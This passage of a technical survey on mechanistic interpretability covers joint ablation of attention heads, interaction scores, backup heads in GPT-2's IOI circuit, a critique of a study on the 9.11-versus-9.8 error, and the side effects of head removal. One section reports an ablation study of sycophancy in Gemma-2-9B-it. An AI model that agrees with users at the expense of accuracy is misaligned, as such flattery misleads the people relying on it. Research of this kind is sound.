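If the effects had added up, removing both the circuit and the other heads would have lowered the margin by 6.19. Removing both actually lowered it less than removing the circuit alone, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is in place but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone, so removing them too raises the margin by 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

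The effect of ablating a single head can also reverse when other heads are ablated. L10H7 is one of two negative name movers, which work against the correct name. Ablating it raises the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once the three name movers are ablated. Ablating L11H2, one of the eight backup heads, raises the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated. Whether a head is harmful depends on which other heads are active, so an experimenter can't use two suspect heads' separate scores to predict the effect of ablating them together.

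Only joint ablation can show which heads a given head interacts with, because its interaction with the rest of the model is a single overall score. Three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers have practically the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, with a cross-interaction of at most 0.02 in size. All four have negative interaction scores, which might suggest that they compensate when the name movers are removed. L10H2 has an interaction score of only −0.07, yet its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed.

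### Effects that no pair reveals

Testing every pair may not be enough either. Suppose any one of three heads can supply the full −1.5 push towards the wrong answer, and everything else adds +1.0. The margin stays at −0.5 until all three heads are ablated, then rises to +1.0. Each pair of these heads has an interaction of −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so searching every pair would find nothing, although each head has a Shapley value of 0.5.

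The joint effect of removing $k$ heads generally consists of $k$ single effects and $2^k - k - 1$ interactions among pairs, triples and larger sets. For ten heads, there are 1,013 interactions.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed number per pair can't always represent how inputs interact. Their central example is a rule that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Any two inputs reveal nothing about the output without the third. They prove that some established interaction scores give every pair zero, while others spread the three-way effect across the pairs as values of +1/4 or −1/4, which wrongly suggests that the inputs interact in pairs. The proof covers this kind of case and does not rule out single scores in all others.

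Their alternative gives each head three scores. Let $g_i(C)$ be the rise in the margin from switching head $i$ on when only the set $C$ of the other studied heads is active. Then

$$U_i = \min_C g_i(C), \qquad R_i = g_i(\varnothing) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C g_i(C) - g_i(\varnothing)$$

$U$, the head's unique contribution, is what it adds in the least favourable setting. $R$, its redundancy, is how much of its solo contribution other heads can make superfluous. $S$, its synergy, is how much more it can add alongside the most helpful combination of other heads than alone. If two heads can each add +1.5 towards the right answer on their own, and having both adds nothing further, each has $U = 0$, $R = 1.5$ and $S = 0$.

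The labels are wrong when the heads support an error. In the pre-emption example, switching A on alone changes the margin by −1.5, and switching it on when B is active changes nothing. This gives $U = -1.5$, $R = 0$ and $S = 1.5$, so a pair of perfect substitutes appears to be pure synergy. An experimenter studying an error should therefore reverse the sign of the margin first, so that an increase favors the wrong answer.

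Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 possible subsets of ten heads from the IOI circuit, replacing each inactive head's output with its average. They ran every subset on 30 prompts and repeated this with five samples of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. For each pair of heads, they also recorded the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy across all on/off settings of the other eight.

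| Pair of roles | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |

The results for pairs with different roles fit what researchers already knew about the circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name by separate routes, so they can replace each other. S-inhibition heads depend on information from induction heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same dependence with a different replacement method, which makes it more credible. In every such pair, each head mattered less once the other was ablated.

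The results for heads with the same role are less clear. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that these heads would mainly be redundant, and they state in their summary that the prediction held. But their averages show more synergy than redundancy among both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. When they extended the analysis to 26 heads, both groups showed slightly more redundancy than synergy.

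The scores also depend on which heads the experimenter includes, because all other heads stay active. For the S-inhibition head L8H6, the solo contribution fell from 0.467 in the ten-head study to 0.017 in the 26-head study, while its synergy rose from 1.348 to 2.568. Each pair score is an extreme over many settings, so the interaction it measures may occur in a heavily ablated model and not in the one that made the error.

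### Pairs and groups in a study of sycophancy

The IOI experiments concern a task the model performs well. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tested heads jointly while studying a fault, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, a nine-billion-parameter Google model, descriptions of 948 situations involving social pressure. They used system prompts to tell the model to play a person who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict.

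They then zeroed heads in six layers and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 had at least 1.5 times as much effect on the warm persona as on the others. No head was selective for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance.

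For pairs of heads, Jain and colleagues divided the effect of removing both heads by the sum of the effects of removing each alone. They called pairs with a ratio above 1 synergistic and those with a ratio below 1 redundant.

| Heads removed (warm persona) | Joint effect | Sum of separate effects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.740 |
| L26H6 and L22H9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.507 |
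| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.235 |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.161 |
| Six priority heads | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.176 |
| Ten priority heads | 0.070 | 0.072 | 0.963 |

If heads compensate for one another, removing either alone should have little effect and removing both should have a large one, giving a ratio above 1. Jain and colleagues, however, describe the heads with low ratios as backups that compensate for one another. For L22H10 and L22H11, the separate effects sum to 0.019, so removing at least one of them alone must have an effect of 0.0095 or more. Removing both had a smaller effect, 0.004, so the two removals seem to have partly cancelled each other out.

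The heads may not have interacted at all. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two removals shift the logits by the same amount in the same direction, removing both doubles the shift and produces four times the KL divergence of one removal, which gives a ratio of 2. If the shifts are equal and opposite, they cancel and the ratio is 0. The ratio can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 2 even when the two effects are additive, and every pair in the study falls within that range. The margin avoids this problem because additive effects on the logits give an interaction of exactly zero.

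KL divergence also measures only how much a removal changed the next-token probabilities, not whether the model became more or less inclined to agree. The study therefore doesn't establish that removing any of these heads reduces sycophancy. It does suggest that no small group of heads controls the behaviour, because removing ten together had only 1.6–4.4% of the effect of removing a layer's full output.

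### The cost of testing everything

The number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024.

| Heads in the model | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | about $2 \times 10^{43}$ |
| 1,024 | 523,776 | 178,433,024 | about $2 \times 10^{308}$ |

Each combination of heads needs at least one run for every prompt and every kind of replacement. Testing all pairs is feasible in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but testing all subsets is impossible in either model. Aghilar and colleagues could test every subset because they considered only ten heads.

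A large search also finds pairs that repair an error by chance. If 1% of irrelevant pairs did so, a search through 10,296 pairs would find about 103 of them. Anyone who finds a pair this way should compare it with random pairs and test it on prompts not used in the search.

Experimenters can run fewer tests by grouping heads by function and removing whole groups. The IOI circuit has seven classes of head, so there are 21 pairs of classes to test instead of 325 pairs of heads. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by removing a whole class. But grouping heads this way requires knowing what they do, which is unlikely for an error that nobody understands. Opposite effects within a group can also cancel out, and a backup may not resemble the heads it replaces. For example, L11H2 pushes towards the wrong name until the name movers are removed, so an experimenter who sorted heads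 by their behaviour in the intact model would not group it with the name movers.

An alternative is to remove random sets of heads and then work out which ones mattered. A random set of 14 heads contains 91 pairs, so any given pair among 144 heads appears about once in 113 sets. A given triple appears about once in 1,339 sets, which makes larger combinations easy to miss. Removing the other 12 heads in the set may also do enough damage to hide the effect of the pair. This is a particular problem when estimating Shapley values from random orders of removal, because on average about 71 of the other 143 heads are already gone when a given head is removed, so most of the measurements being averaged come from a model that hardly works.

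Sampling also biases the three-part scores. A head's unique contribution is its minimum over all settings, and an incomplete sample may miss the setting that gives this minimum. Aghilar and colleagues point out that the estimate can therefore be too high but not too low. Even when the estimate is positive, the head may add nothing or do harm in a setting that was not sampled.

Gradient approximations are much cheaper. The gradient of the margin gives its rate of change with respect to every head's output at once, and multiplying it by the planned change in each output predicts the effect of each ablation:

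$$\Delta M \approx \nabla_{a} M \cdot (a_{\text{replacement}} - a)$$

This gradient approximation needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model, plus the replacement values. However, its prediction for two heads is always the sum of the two separate predictions, so the estimated interaction is always zero. The approximation is also poor where a unit is close to saturation. In the earlier example of such a unit, removing both heads lowers its output from 0.9997 to 0.5, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.003. Gradients can help find heads with large separate effects, but a low score is not a good reason to exclude a head from joint tests.

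Attention patterns are also an unreliable way to choose which heads to ablate. Jain and colleagues found that L26H12's attention shifted more than any other head's under the sycophantic personas, yet ablating it barely changed the output. L30H7 looked ordinary on all six of their attention measures, but ablating it had the strongest effect specific to sycophancy relative to the neutral persona.

Sequential removal needs the fewest runs of any method that uses real ablations. Choosing five heads one at a time from 144 takes 144 + 143 + 142 + 141 + 140 = 710 runs per prompt. The method can miss pre-emption, but the experimenter can reduce this risk by choosing the first head for its direct contribution. In the pre-emption example, that head is A. After A is removed, removing B raises the margin by 1.5 and the search can continue.

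This variant will still miss a pair whose active member works indirectly, by changing what later heads attend to, because such a head may contribute almost nothing directly. If the experimenter has a shortlist of 20 suspects from other evidence, testing all 190 pairs among them is a reasonable supplement. The experimenter can then use the four-run formula to check whether both removals are needed, since a pair that repairs the error is not a joint cause if removing just one of its heads is enough.

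## Does a cause found on one prompt hold on others?

Suppose a search through pairs of heads finds that removing A and B together changes the answer from "clock" to "receiver" on the failing prompt, while removing either alone does not. This supports the claim that A and B jointly produced that wrong answer. The claim that they are the reason the model loses track of observers who turn round needs different evidence, because it is about a kind of error rather than one output.

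The claim about the single output depends on whether the repair works with other replacements and whether the two heads pushed towards "clock" in the intact run. Testing more prompts helps little with that claim. To test the claim about a kind of error, the experimenter has to define which prompts belong to that kind and then measure how often removing the heads repairs the answer. A head may cause one error through an accident of wording and matter nowhere else, or it may cause most errors of a certain kind but play no part in the one that started the investigation.

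Méloux and colleagues express the difference statistically. Let $S(e, x, x')$ be the effect on prompt $x$ of replacing component $e$'s value with its value on prompt $x'$. A general claim concerns the average of this effect over a distribution $D$ of prompts:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim D}\,[\,S(e, x, x')\,]$$

When they calculated exact effects for the connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Heads with that much variation would make unreliable repairs. Suppose the margin is −0.5 on every prompt in a set, and removing a head raises it by 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the effects follow a bell curve, the rise exceeds 0.5 on only 77% of the prompts, so the error survives on the other 23%. (Self-repair also varies from prompt to prompt, which adds to the spread.)

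### When rewording changes the circuit

A model may also use different components for different wordings of the same task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to subjects. The prompts came from several templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for different words. For each prompt, the researchers identified a circuit, the set of the most important connections in the model. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but had almost nothing in common between groups.

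They also found template-dependent circuits on two other tasks and in a second small model. In one case, they took a circuit found on one prompt and patched it on another, where it should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones. Since the number of possible templates is practically unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

Méloux and colleagues found smaller differences between circuits. Circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.799, where 1 means identical. Redrawing the sample from the same prompts changed the circuits more, with an overlap of 0.561. However, their figure for paraphrases excludes verb matching, where Wu and colleagues found the sharp split. They also averaged scores over a dataset before selecting each circuit, and an average over several templates can be stable even if the circuits for individual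 prompts differ.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) found that circuits for the IOI task form clusters, and that heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters. A head could therefore contribute to an error in two templates for different reasons, so finding the same head in both does not establish a shared cause. An experimenter who has repaired an error in one template should test the same heads in other templates, since changing only the names or numbers may leave the mechanism unchanged.

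### The 9.11 error

Some language models wrongly answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes this mistake in some prompt formats but not others. The model always answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" correctly when the prompt ended with "Answer:", but always incorrectly when the prompt put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. In the official chat format, it was wrong 95% of the time.

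The repair in this study is a transplant, so it does not involve removing heads. Sandoval ran the model on the working format, saved the attention from layer 10, and copied it into a run on the failing format. This corrected the answer, and copying in the opposite direction produced the error. Doing the same with layer 9 or layer 11 did not work. Sandoval then transplanted the attention of only some of the layer's 32 heads and reported the following:

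- No single head repairs the error.
- Any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads repair it every time.
- Sets of 7 or fewer even-numbered heads never do.
- No combination of odd-numbered heads does.

The odd-numbered heads are a good control because they come from the same layer and the same donor run. But a successful transplant shows only that attention from the working format is sufficient to correct the answer, not that switching off any head in the failing run would correct it.

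The paper also contains several statements that are hard to reconcile:

| Point | One statement | Another statement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads needed in layer 10 | All 32, with no partial success from any subset | Any 8 even-numbered heads |
| One even-numbered head alone | Repairs the error every time | Never repairs it |
| The "Q:" and "A:" format | Always wrong | Always right, and used as the correct example |
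| What the transplant copies | Attention outputs | Attention weights |

The first conflict may be left over from an earlier stage of the work, since Sandoval later writes that all 32 heads "appeared necessary". The last conflict affects the interpretation, because attention outputs from a run that answers the same question correctly could carry the answer itself into the failing run, while attention weights would only change which tokens the heads attend to.

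It is also unclear which words the transplant matches up. Sandoval describes copying by position number, over as many positions as the two prompts share. But the failing prompt begins with "Q:", which puts each word of the question slightly later than in the working prompt, so the same position number refers to different words. The failing prompt is also longer, so the procedure as described would copy nothing into its last few tokens, including the one from which the model predicts its answer.

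Sandoval's explanation for the threshold of eight heads does not fit the reported results. Sandoval used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, and proposes that a correct comparison needs five particular features. Each even-numbered head supplies two or three of them, and any eight heads supposedly supply all five. But if every set of eight supplies a given feature, at most seven of the 16 heads can lack it, so at most one set of seven can miss it. With five features, at most five of the 11,440 possible sets of seven would fail, yet Sandoval reports that they all do.

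### What a thousand repetitions add

Sandoval reports that the transplant worked in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. But Sandoval ran the trials at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely token, and fixed the random seed and ran one prompt at a time to keep the results deterministic. Repeating a prompt under these settings should give the same output every time. The repetitions can show whether tiny rounding differences in the hardware ever change the answer, but not whether the transplant works on other prompts.

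The evidence for a claim about decimal comparisons in general is one success in one case. A standard confidence interval for the success rate would run from 21% to 100%, and even that assumes the case was drawn at random from all such comparisons. But Sandoval chose it because the model was known to fail on it.

Some of the reported error rates do not fit deterministic runs either. The rate for the chat format is 95%, but identical runs would give either 0% or 100%. Sandoval also tested other models ten times each at temperature 0 and lists error rates such as 85% and 95%, although ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. It is unclear how the tests of head combinations fit into the stated 4–5 hours of computing. Trying every set of even-numbered heads and every set of odd-numbered heads 50 times would take about 6.6 million runs, or at least 360 a second.

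The five pairs of numbers that Sandoval tried are more informative than the repetitions:

| Pair | Answer in the failing format | Effect of the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | repaired |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | wrong | not repaired |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | – |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | – |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | – |

The error appeared in two pairs, and the transplant repaired one of them. Sandoval nevertheless says the intervention succeeds whenever the error appears, gives a figure of 80%, and elsewhere counts four successes in five. With one success in two, the confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 9% to 91%. The failure is only weak evidence against the method, because the model's answer to 10.9 and 10.11 was unclear even in the working format, so the donor run may not have contained a correct answer.

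The same table can be used to test a rival explanation from *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), which attributes this type of error to tokenisation. On this account, the model splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", compares the final tokens, and treats 9.11 as the larger number because 11 is more than 9. If so, the model should get all five pairs wrong, since the smaller number always has the larger final token, but it got three right. Tokenisation alone also does not explain why the same numbers cause an error in one format and not in another.

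Alternatively, 9.11 may be a special case. Sandoval mentions earlier work with Monitor, a tool for inspecting neurons. Its developers suspected that neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses contributed to the error, and suppressing these neurons reduced the error rate by 21%.

As of October 2026, searches for follow-up work turn up restatements of Sandoval's result but no independent replication or published criticism. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a summary from Sandoval's own university, describes a 60% improvement in accuracy, but in the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that must be replaced for the repair to work.

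*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives an independent account of number comparison, in which one head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the second and 12 neurons compare them. This differs from Sandoval's account of a vote among eight interchangeable heads, but does not refute it, because the task and set-up also differ.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* replicates a study of how models choose between a known fact and a false statement in the prompt. It reproduces the original findings about specialised heads on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, then repeats the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

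### Errors in longer outputs

The 9.11 error shows up in the first few tokens of the answer. In longer reasoning, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, located errors by finding the first wrong token. They used tasks that can be made longer without needing a new skill, such as multiplying numbers with more digits, and sorted the errors by type. In one 50-step task, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. An experimenter can keep all the text before the first wrong token and measure the margin at that token as usual.

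The first wrong token may not cause the wrong final answer, however. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), numerical errors inserted into the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct carried through to the answer in about 78% of cases on a multistep arithmetic task, but in only about 12% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On a task like GSM8K, the model often recovers from an early error, so a later step may cause the wrong answer.

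The experimenter must then decide at which positions to ablate a head. Removing it at every position also changes how the model processes the reasoning it had already written when it made the mistake. Removing it only at the position that predicts the wrong token avoids this, but misses any head that contributed to the error at an earlier position. Li and colleagues looked for heads that write the answer at the last position, and for heads that process earlier information at all positions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing any one of four such processing heads raised the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6. They also checked the repairs on 100 newly sampled errors from each of two tasks.

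These measurements keep the earlier text fixed, which makes the runs easy to compare but limits what they can show. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, estimates the influence of a reasoning step by blocking attention to it while the model predicts a later token. The method doesn't account for how the step has already altered the model's processing of the steps after it, so it cannot show what the model would have written without the step.

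If the model writes freely after the ablation, we can test whether its final answer improves, which is usually what matters in practice. Li and colleagues built a system that removes heads during generation when the model is uncertain about the next token, using a small classifier to choose the heads. Averaged over seven tasks and three random seeds, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 48.5%. When the researchers told the system where the errors were, accuracy reached 61.3%. The classifier's success rate at choosing the right head was 79.6% on the kinds of task it had trained on, but 53.4% on unfamiliar ones.

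A repair at one token can have little effect on a long answer because the remaining steps can still go wrong. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 50 are right 61% of the time. An ablation that prevents half of the errors at each step raises this to 78%.

Free generation is harder to score as well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted a confident wrong answer into Llama's reasoning on GSM8K, and 97.7% of the continuations were empty because the model treated the answer as final and stopped. An ablation could also make a model stop early, and a search for wrong tokens would then find none. The experimenter needs a rule for scoring empty and incoherent outputs before counting repairs.

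If the model samples its tokens at random, some errors will disappear without any intervention. Suppose an experimenter collects 20 prompts that the model got wrong once but would get right 30% of the time. Rerunning them with an irrelevant head removed should still produce about six apparent repairs. The experimenter therefore has to compare the ablated runs with fresh runs of the intact model on the same prompts, not with the original failures.

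*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that rescaling a fixed set of heads throughout the generated answer corrected half of the model's failures on word problems containing an irrelevant clause. The study compared this set with an equal number of random heads from outside layers 23–36. This comparison controls for the number of heads, but it doesn't show whether other heads in the same layers as the fixed set would have worked too.

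### A protocol for repeated interventions

To test whether a set of heads causes a kind of error, an experimenter could proceed as follows.

1. **Define the error.** Decide which prompts count, what the right and wrong answers are, and how to score outputs that are neither.
2. **Vary the prompts.** Write paraphrases from several templates, with different names or numbers. Reserve some prompts, including whole templates, for the final test.
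3. **Choose the heads.** Search only the prompts that are not held out. Redraw that sample many times to see whether the search keeps finding the same heads.
4. **Repeat the intervention.** On the held-out prompts, remove the chosen heads using at least two kinds of replacement, and remove matched random heads for comparison. If decoding is random, use several seeds for the ablated and intact models alike.
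5. **Report the range.** Give the number of errors repaired, an interval, and the prompts on which the repair failed.

For the third step, Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 redrawn samples and tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Their own circuits averaged well below this. Step four includes a second replacement because of the forum experiment described earlier, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*. Its author had half-drafted a write-up of the zero-ablation result before trying mean ablation.

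Any report of the results needs to define "seed", because its meaning varies. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), changing the seed changes which prompts enter the sample. In free generation, it changes which tokens the model samples. Running one prompt with ten token-sampling seeds shows how reliable a repair is on that prompt, but doesn't test it on others.

The interval in step five can be a Wilson interval, which behaves sensibly when the sample is small or the proportion is close to 0 or 1. With a repair rate of $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

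$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If removing the heads repairs the output on 18 of 20 paraphrases, the repair rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. With 180 repairs in 200 paraphrases, the interval narrows to 85–93%.

Both intervals assume that the prompts are independent, but paraphrases rarely are. If the 20 prompts consist of five from each of four templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 6.7 independent prompts. The interval then widens to roughly 52–99%. Adding new templates would narrow it more than adding prompts to the existing ones.

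A search through single heads produces false positives, just as a search through pairs does. If none of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B affects the error and the experimenter tests each at a 5% error rate, about 51 will look significant by chance:

$$1{,}024 \times 0.05 = 51.2$$

One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which requires a $p$-value below 0.00005 for each head. If the $p$-values come from comparisons with random interventions, as in the formula given earlier, this takes at least 20,479 random draws. Controlling the false-discovery rate is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. *Start Making Sense(s)* applies such a correction across all heads and all the stages of training that it examines. Testing the selected heads again on held-out prompts also helps, because a second test at 5% would leave two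 or three of the 51 false positives.

Held-out prompts can also strengthen a negative result. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in mathematics and reports that no single attention head carries the wrong sign. In a Qwen model, zeroing all the attention heads in layer 77 at once corrected none of the 44 errors used for discovery and none of the 147 held out. The upper limit of the Wilson interval for 0 out of 147 is about 2.5%, so zeroing these heads is unlikely to correct more than a small share of similar errors. The heads could still contribute to errors that other components would produce without them.

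## When does removing a head repair one error and break other behaviour?

Testing a head's removal on held-out errors measures how often it corrects the fault, but not how it affects prompts that the model already answers correctly. A head that causes errors on some prompts may produce the right answer on others.

Let $M(x)$ be the margin on prompt $x$ and $h(x)$ the head's contribution to it. If contributions add up and later components do not respond, removing the head changes the margin to $M(x) - h(x)$. The answer changes only where the margin changes sign:

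$$\text{repaired: } h(x) < M(x) < 0 \qquad\qquad \text{broken: } 0 < M(x) < h(x)$$

Removal repairs a wrong answer if the head pushes towards it by more than its lead over the right one. It breaks a right answer if the head supplies more than that answer's whole lead. Here is an invented example with 100 prompts:

| Prompts | Margin before | Head's contribution | Margin after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
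| 20 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 | repaired |
| 30 | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | broken |
| 50 | any | 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

An experimenter who tested only the 20 errors would report a repair rate of 100%. If the model answers the last 50 prompts correctly, its accuracy on the full set falls from 80% to 70%. This 10-point drop understates the change, because half of the answers are now different.

The ten-point fall could also be mistaken for random variation. If a changed answer were equally likely to be a repair or a break, 50 changes would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 30 about 20% of the time. Reporting repairs and breaks separately is therefore better than reporting only the change in accuracy. The net result also depends on the mix of prompts. With 40 prompts of the first kind and 10 of the second, the same removal would raise accuracy by 30 points.

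### What predicts the damage

The 30 broken answers have four things in common: the head is active on those prompts, it supports the right answer, the margins are small, and nothing makes up for the loss. Changing any one of these saves all 30:

| Change to the 30 prompts | Margin after removal | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 30 |
| The head adds nothing | +1.0 | 0 |
| The head adds −1.5 instead of +1.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
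| The margin was +2.0 to begin with | +0.5 | 0 |
| Later components restore 70% of the loss | +0.55 | 0 |

The second and third rows keep the original margin of +1.0, so they assume that other components contribute a different amount.

A backup is only useful if it is selective, because one that also took over on the 20 failing prompts could preserve the errors.

A large margin can keep the right answer ranked first after a head is removed, even if the model's confidence in that answer falls. If the model samples from only two possible answers, a fall in the margin from +2.0 to +0.5 lowers the chance of the right answer from 88% to 62%. A test that always takes the top-ranked answer would show no change.

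An experimenter can forecast some of this damage without removing anything. One ordinary run gives every head's direct contribution, which is enough to count, for each head, the correct answers where $0 < M < h$. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that estimates from direct contributions closely matched the effects of actual ablations on their prompts. The forecast will still be wrong where a backup compensates for the removed head or where the head affects the output mainly through later components.

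It may seem odd that training would leave a head in place if removing it improves the model at something. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* offers a theoretical answer. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves that ablating a head can improve one task and harm another even when training has reached an optimum of the joint objective. A toy example, which is not the one in the proof, shows how this can happen. Let $s$ be the strength of a head, and let the losses on two tasks be

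$$L_A(s) = s^2, \qquad L_B(s) = (2 - s)^2$$

The sum of the two losses is smallest at $s = 1$, where each loss is 1, and training has settled on this compromise between the tasks. Removing the head sets $s$ to 0, which lowers the loss on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the loss on task B from 1 to 4. The theorem shows that such heads can exist, but not how common they are.

Serious damage is not inevitable, since removing GPT-J's false induction heads cost only 1.26 points on prompts with correct labels.

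### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The head L10H7 in GPT-2 small looks harmful on the IOI task, where it pushes against the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined what the same head does on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They found that it has one main role, which happens to be unhelpful on IOI prompts:

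1. Earlier components predict that the next word will be one that has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers that word's logit.

This helps when the repeated word would be a mistake and hurts when it would be correct:

| Text so far | Word the head suppresses | Correct next word | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| All's fair in love and | love | war | helps |
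| Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess | Adobe | passwords | helps |
| An IOI prompt whose answer is "Mary" | Mary | Mary | hurts |

The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head changes the logits when it attends to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also checked which token the head attends to most when the model is about to predict a given token. For 95.72% of tokens, it was an earlier occurrence of the same token.

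The researchers measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by ablating everything else the head does. They compared the model's predictions with those from a full mean ablation of the head's direct effect. Keeping only copy suppression preserved 76.9% of that effect, as measured by KL divergence. The remaining 23.1% may include other functions, and the researchers do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

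On average, L10H7 slightly lowers the model's loss on ordinary text, so removing it makes the model slightly worse. The researchers' chart of the loss under different ablations of the head runs only from 3.030 to 3.044. But about half of the head's benefit comes from the 5% of predictions where it matters most. In a sample of those predictions, 80% were cases of copy suppression. A small test of general ability could easily miss such unevenly spread damage.

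Someone who studied only IOI prompts would have good reason to remove L10H7, though doing so would repair few errors because the head's effect on that task is normally too weak to change the model's top prediction. On other text, removing it would cause unwanted repetitions. McDougall and colleagues also found that L10H7 ranks highest of all the model's heads at suppressing repeats in random token sequences, so it probably doesn't have a special mechanism for names.

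Removing a head may also harm the model's calibration, which may not show up as wrong answers. Most heads in GPT-2 small make its predictions more confident, while L10H7 makes them less so, and the researchers' chart shows it reducing overconfidence more than any other head. However, in one sentence of their appendix they write the opposite, that removing the head's direct effect leaves the model underconfident. They caution that better calibration may be a by-product of copy suppression and not the reason the head exists.

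Copy suppression also helps the model compensate for a removed head. If L10H7 no longer suppresses a word, the model continues to predict it, which activates a second suppressing head, L11H10. Removing a head that copies a wrong word also weakens the suppression of that word, which works against the repair, much as erasure by MLP neurons does. On IOI prompts, L10H7 and L11H10 account for 39% of the compensation after the name movers are removed.

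The detailed evidence comes from one head in a small model. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, but they did not work out the mechanism in those models.

### Heads that respond to irrelevant details

A head that makes a model sensitive to irrelevant details is also a natural candidate for removal. Studdiford and Lupyan tested models on everyday situations. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the model has to decide where the painting is. It is still north of him. Models tended to answer correctly when the object was Chicago but not when it was a painting, even though the answer is the same for both.

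To find the heads behind this sensitivity, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on altered versions of the same prompt. Three versions changed the relation, for example from "north" to "south", which changed the correct answer. Three others changed only an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. A head counted as content-sensitive if the irrelevant changes shifted the margin by much more than the relevant ones did, and as abstraction-sensitive in the reverse case.

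Across 15 models, zeroing the content-sensitive heads reduced the average margin by 0.26 more than zeroing the same number of random heads. The heads that carry distracting details therefore also seem to support correct answers, perhaps because a model must track which object is which before it can reason about them.

In one model, gemma-4-12b, the result was reversed. Zeroing the content-sensitive heads left the margin 0.65 higher than zeroing random heads did, and 3.40 higher on a second set of prompts that differed only in the object. But zeroing the abstraction-sensitive heads left it even higher on both sets. If the content-sensitive heads were the main cause of the errors, removing them should have helped more than removing heads that track the relevant relation. The random heads, which came from outside both groups, may have been more important to this model.

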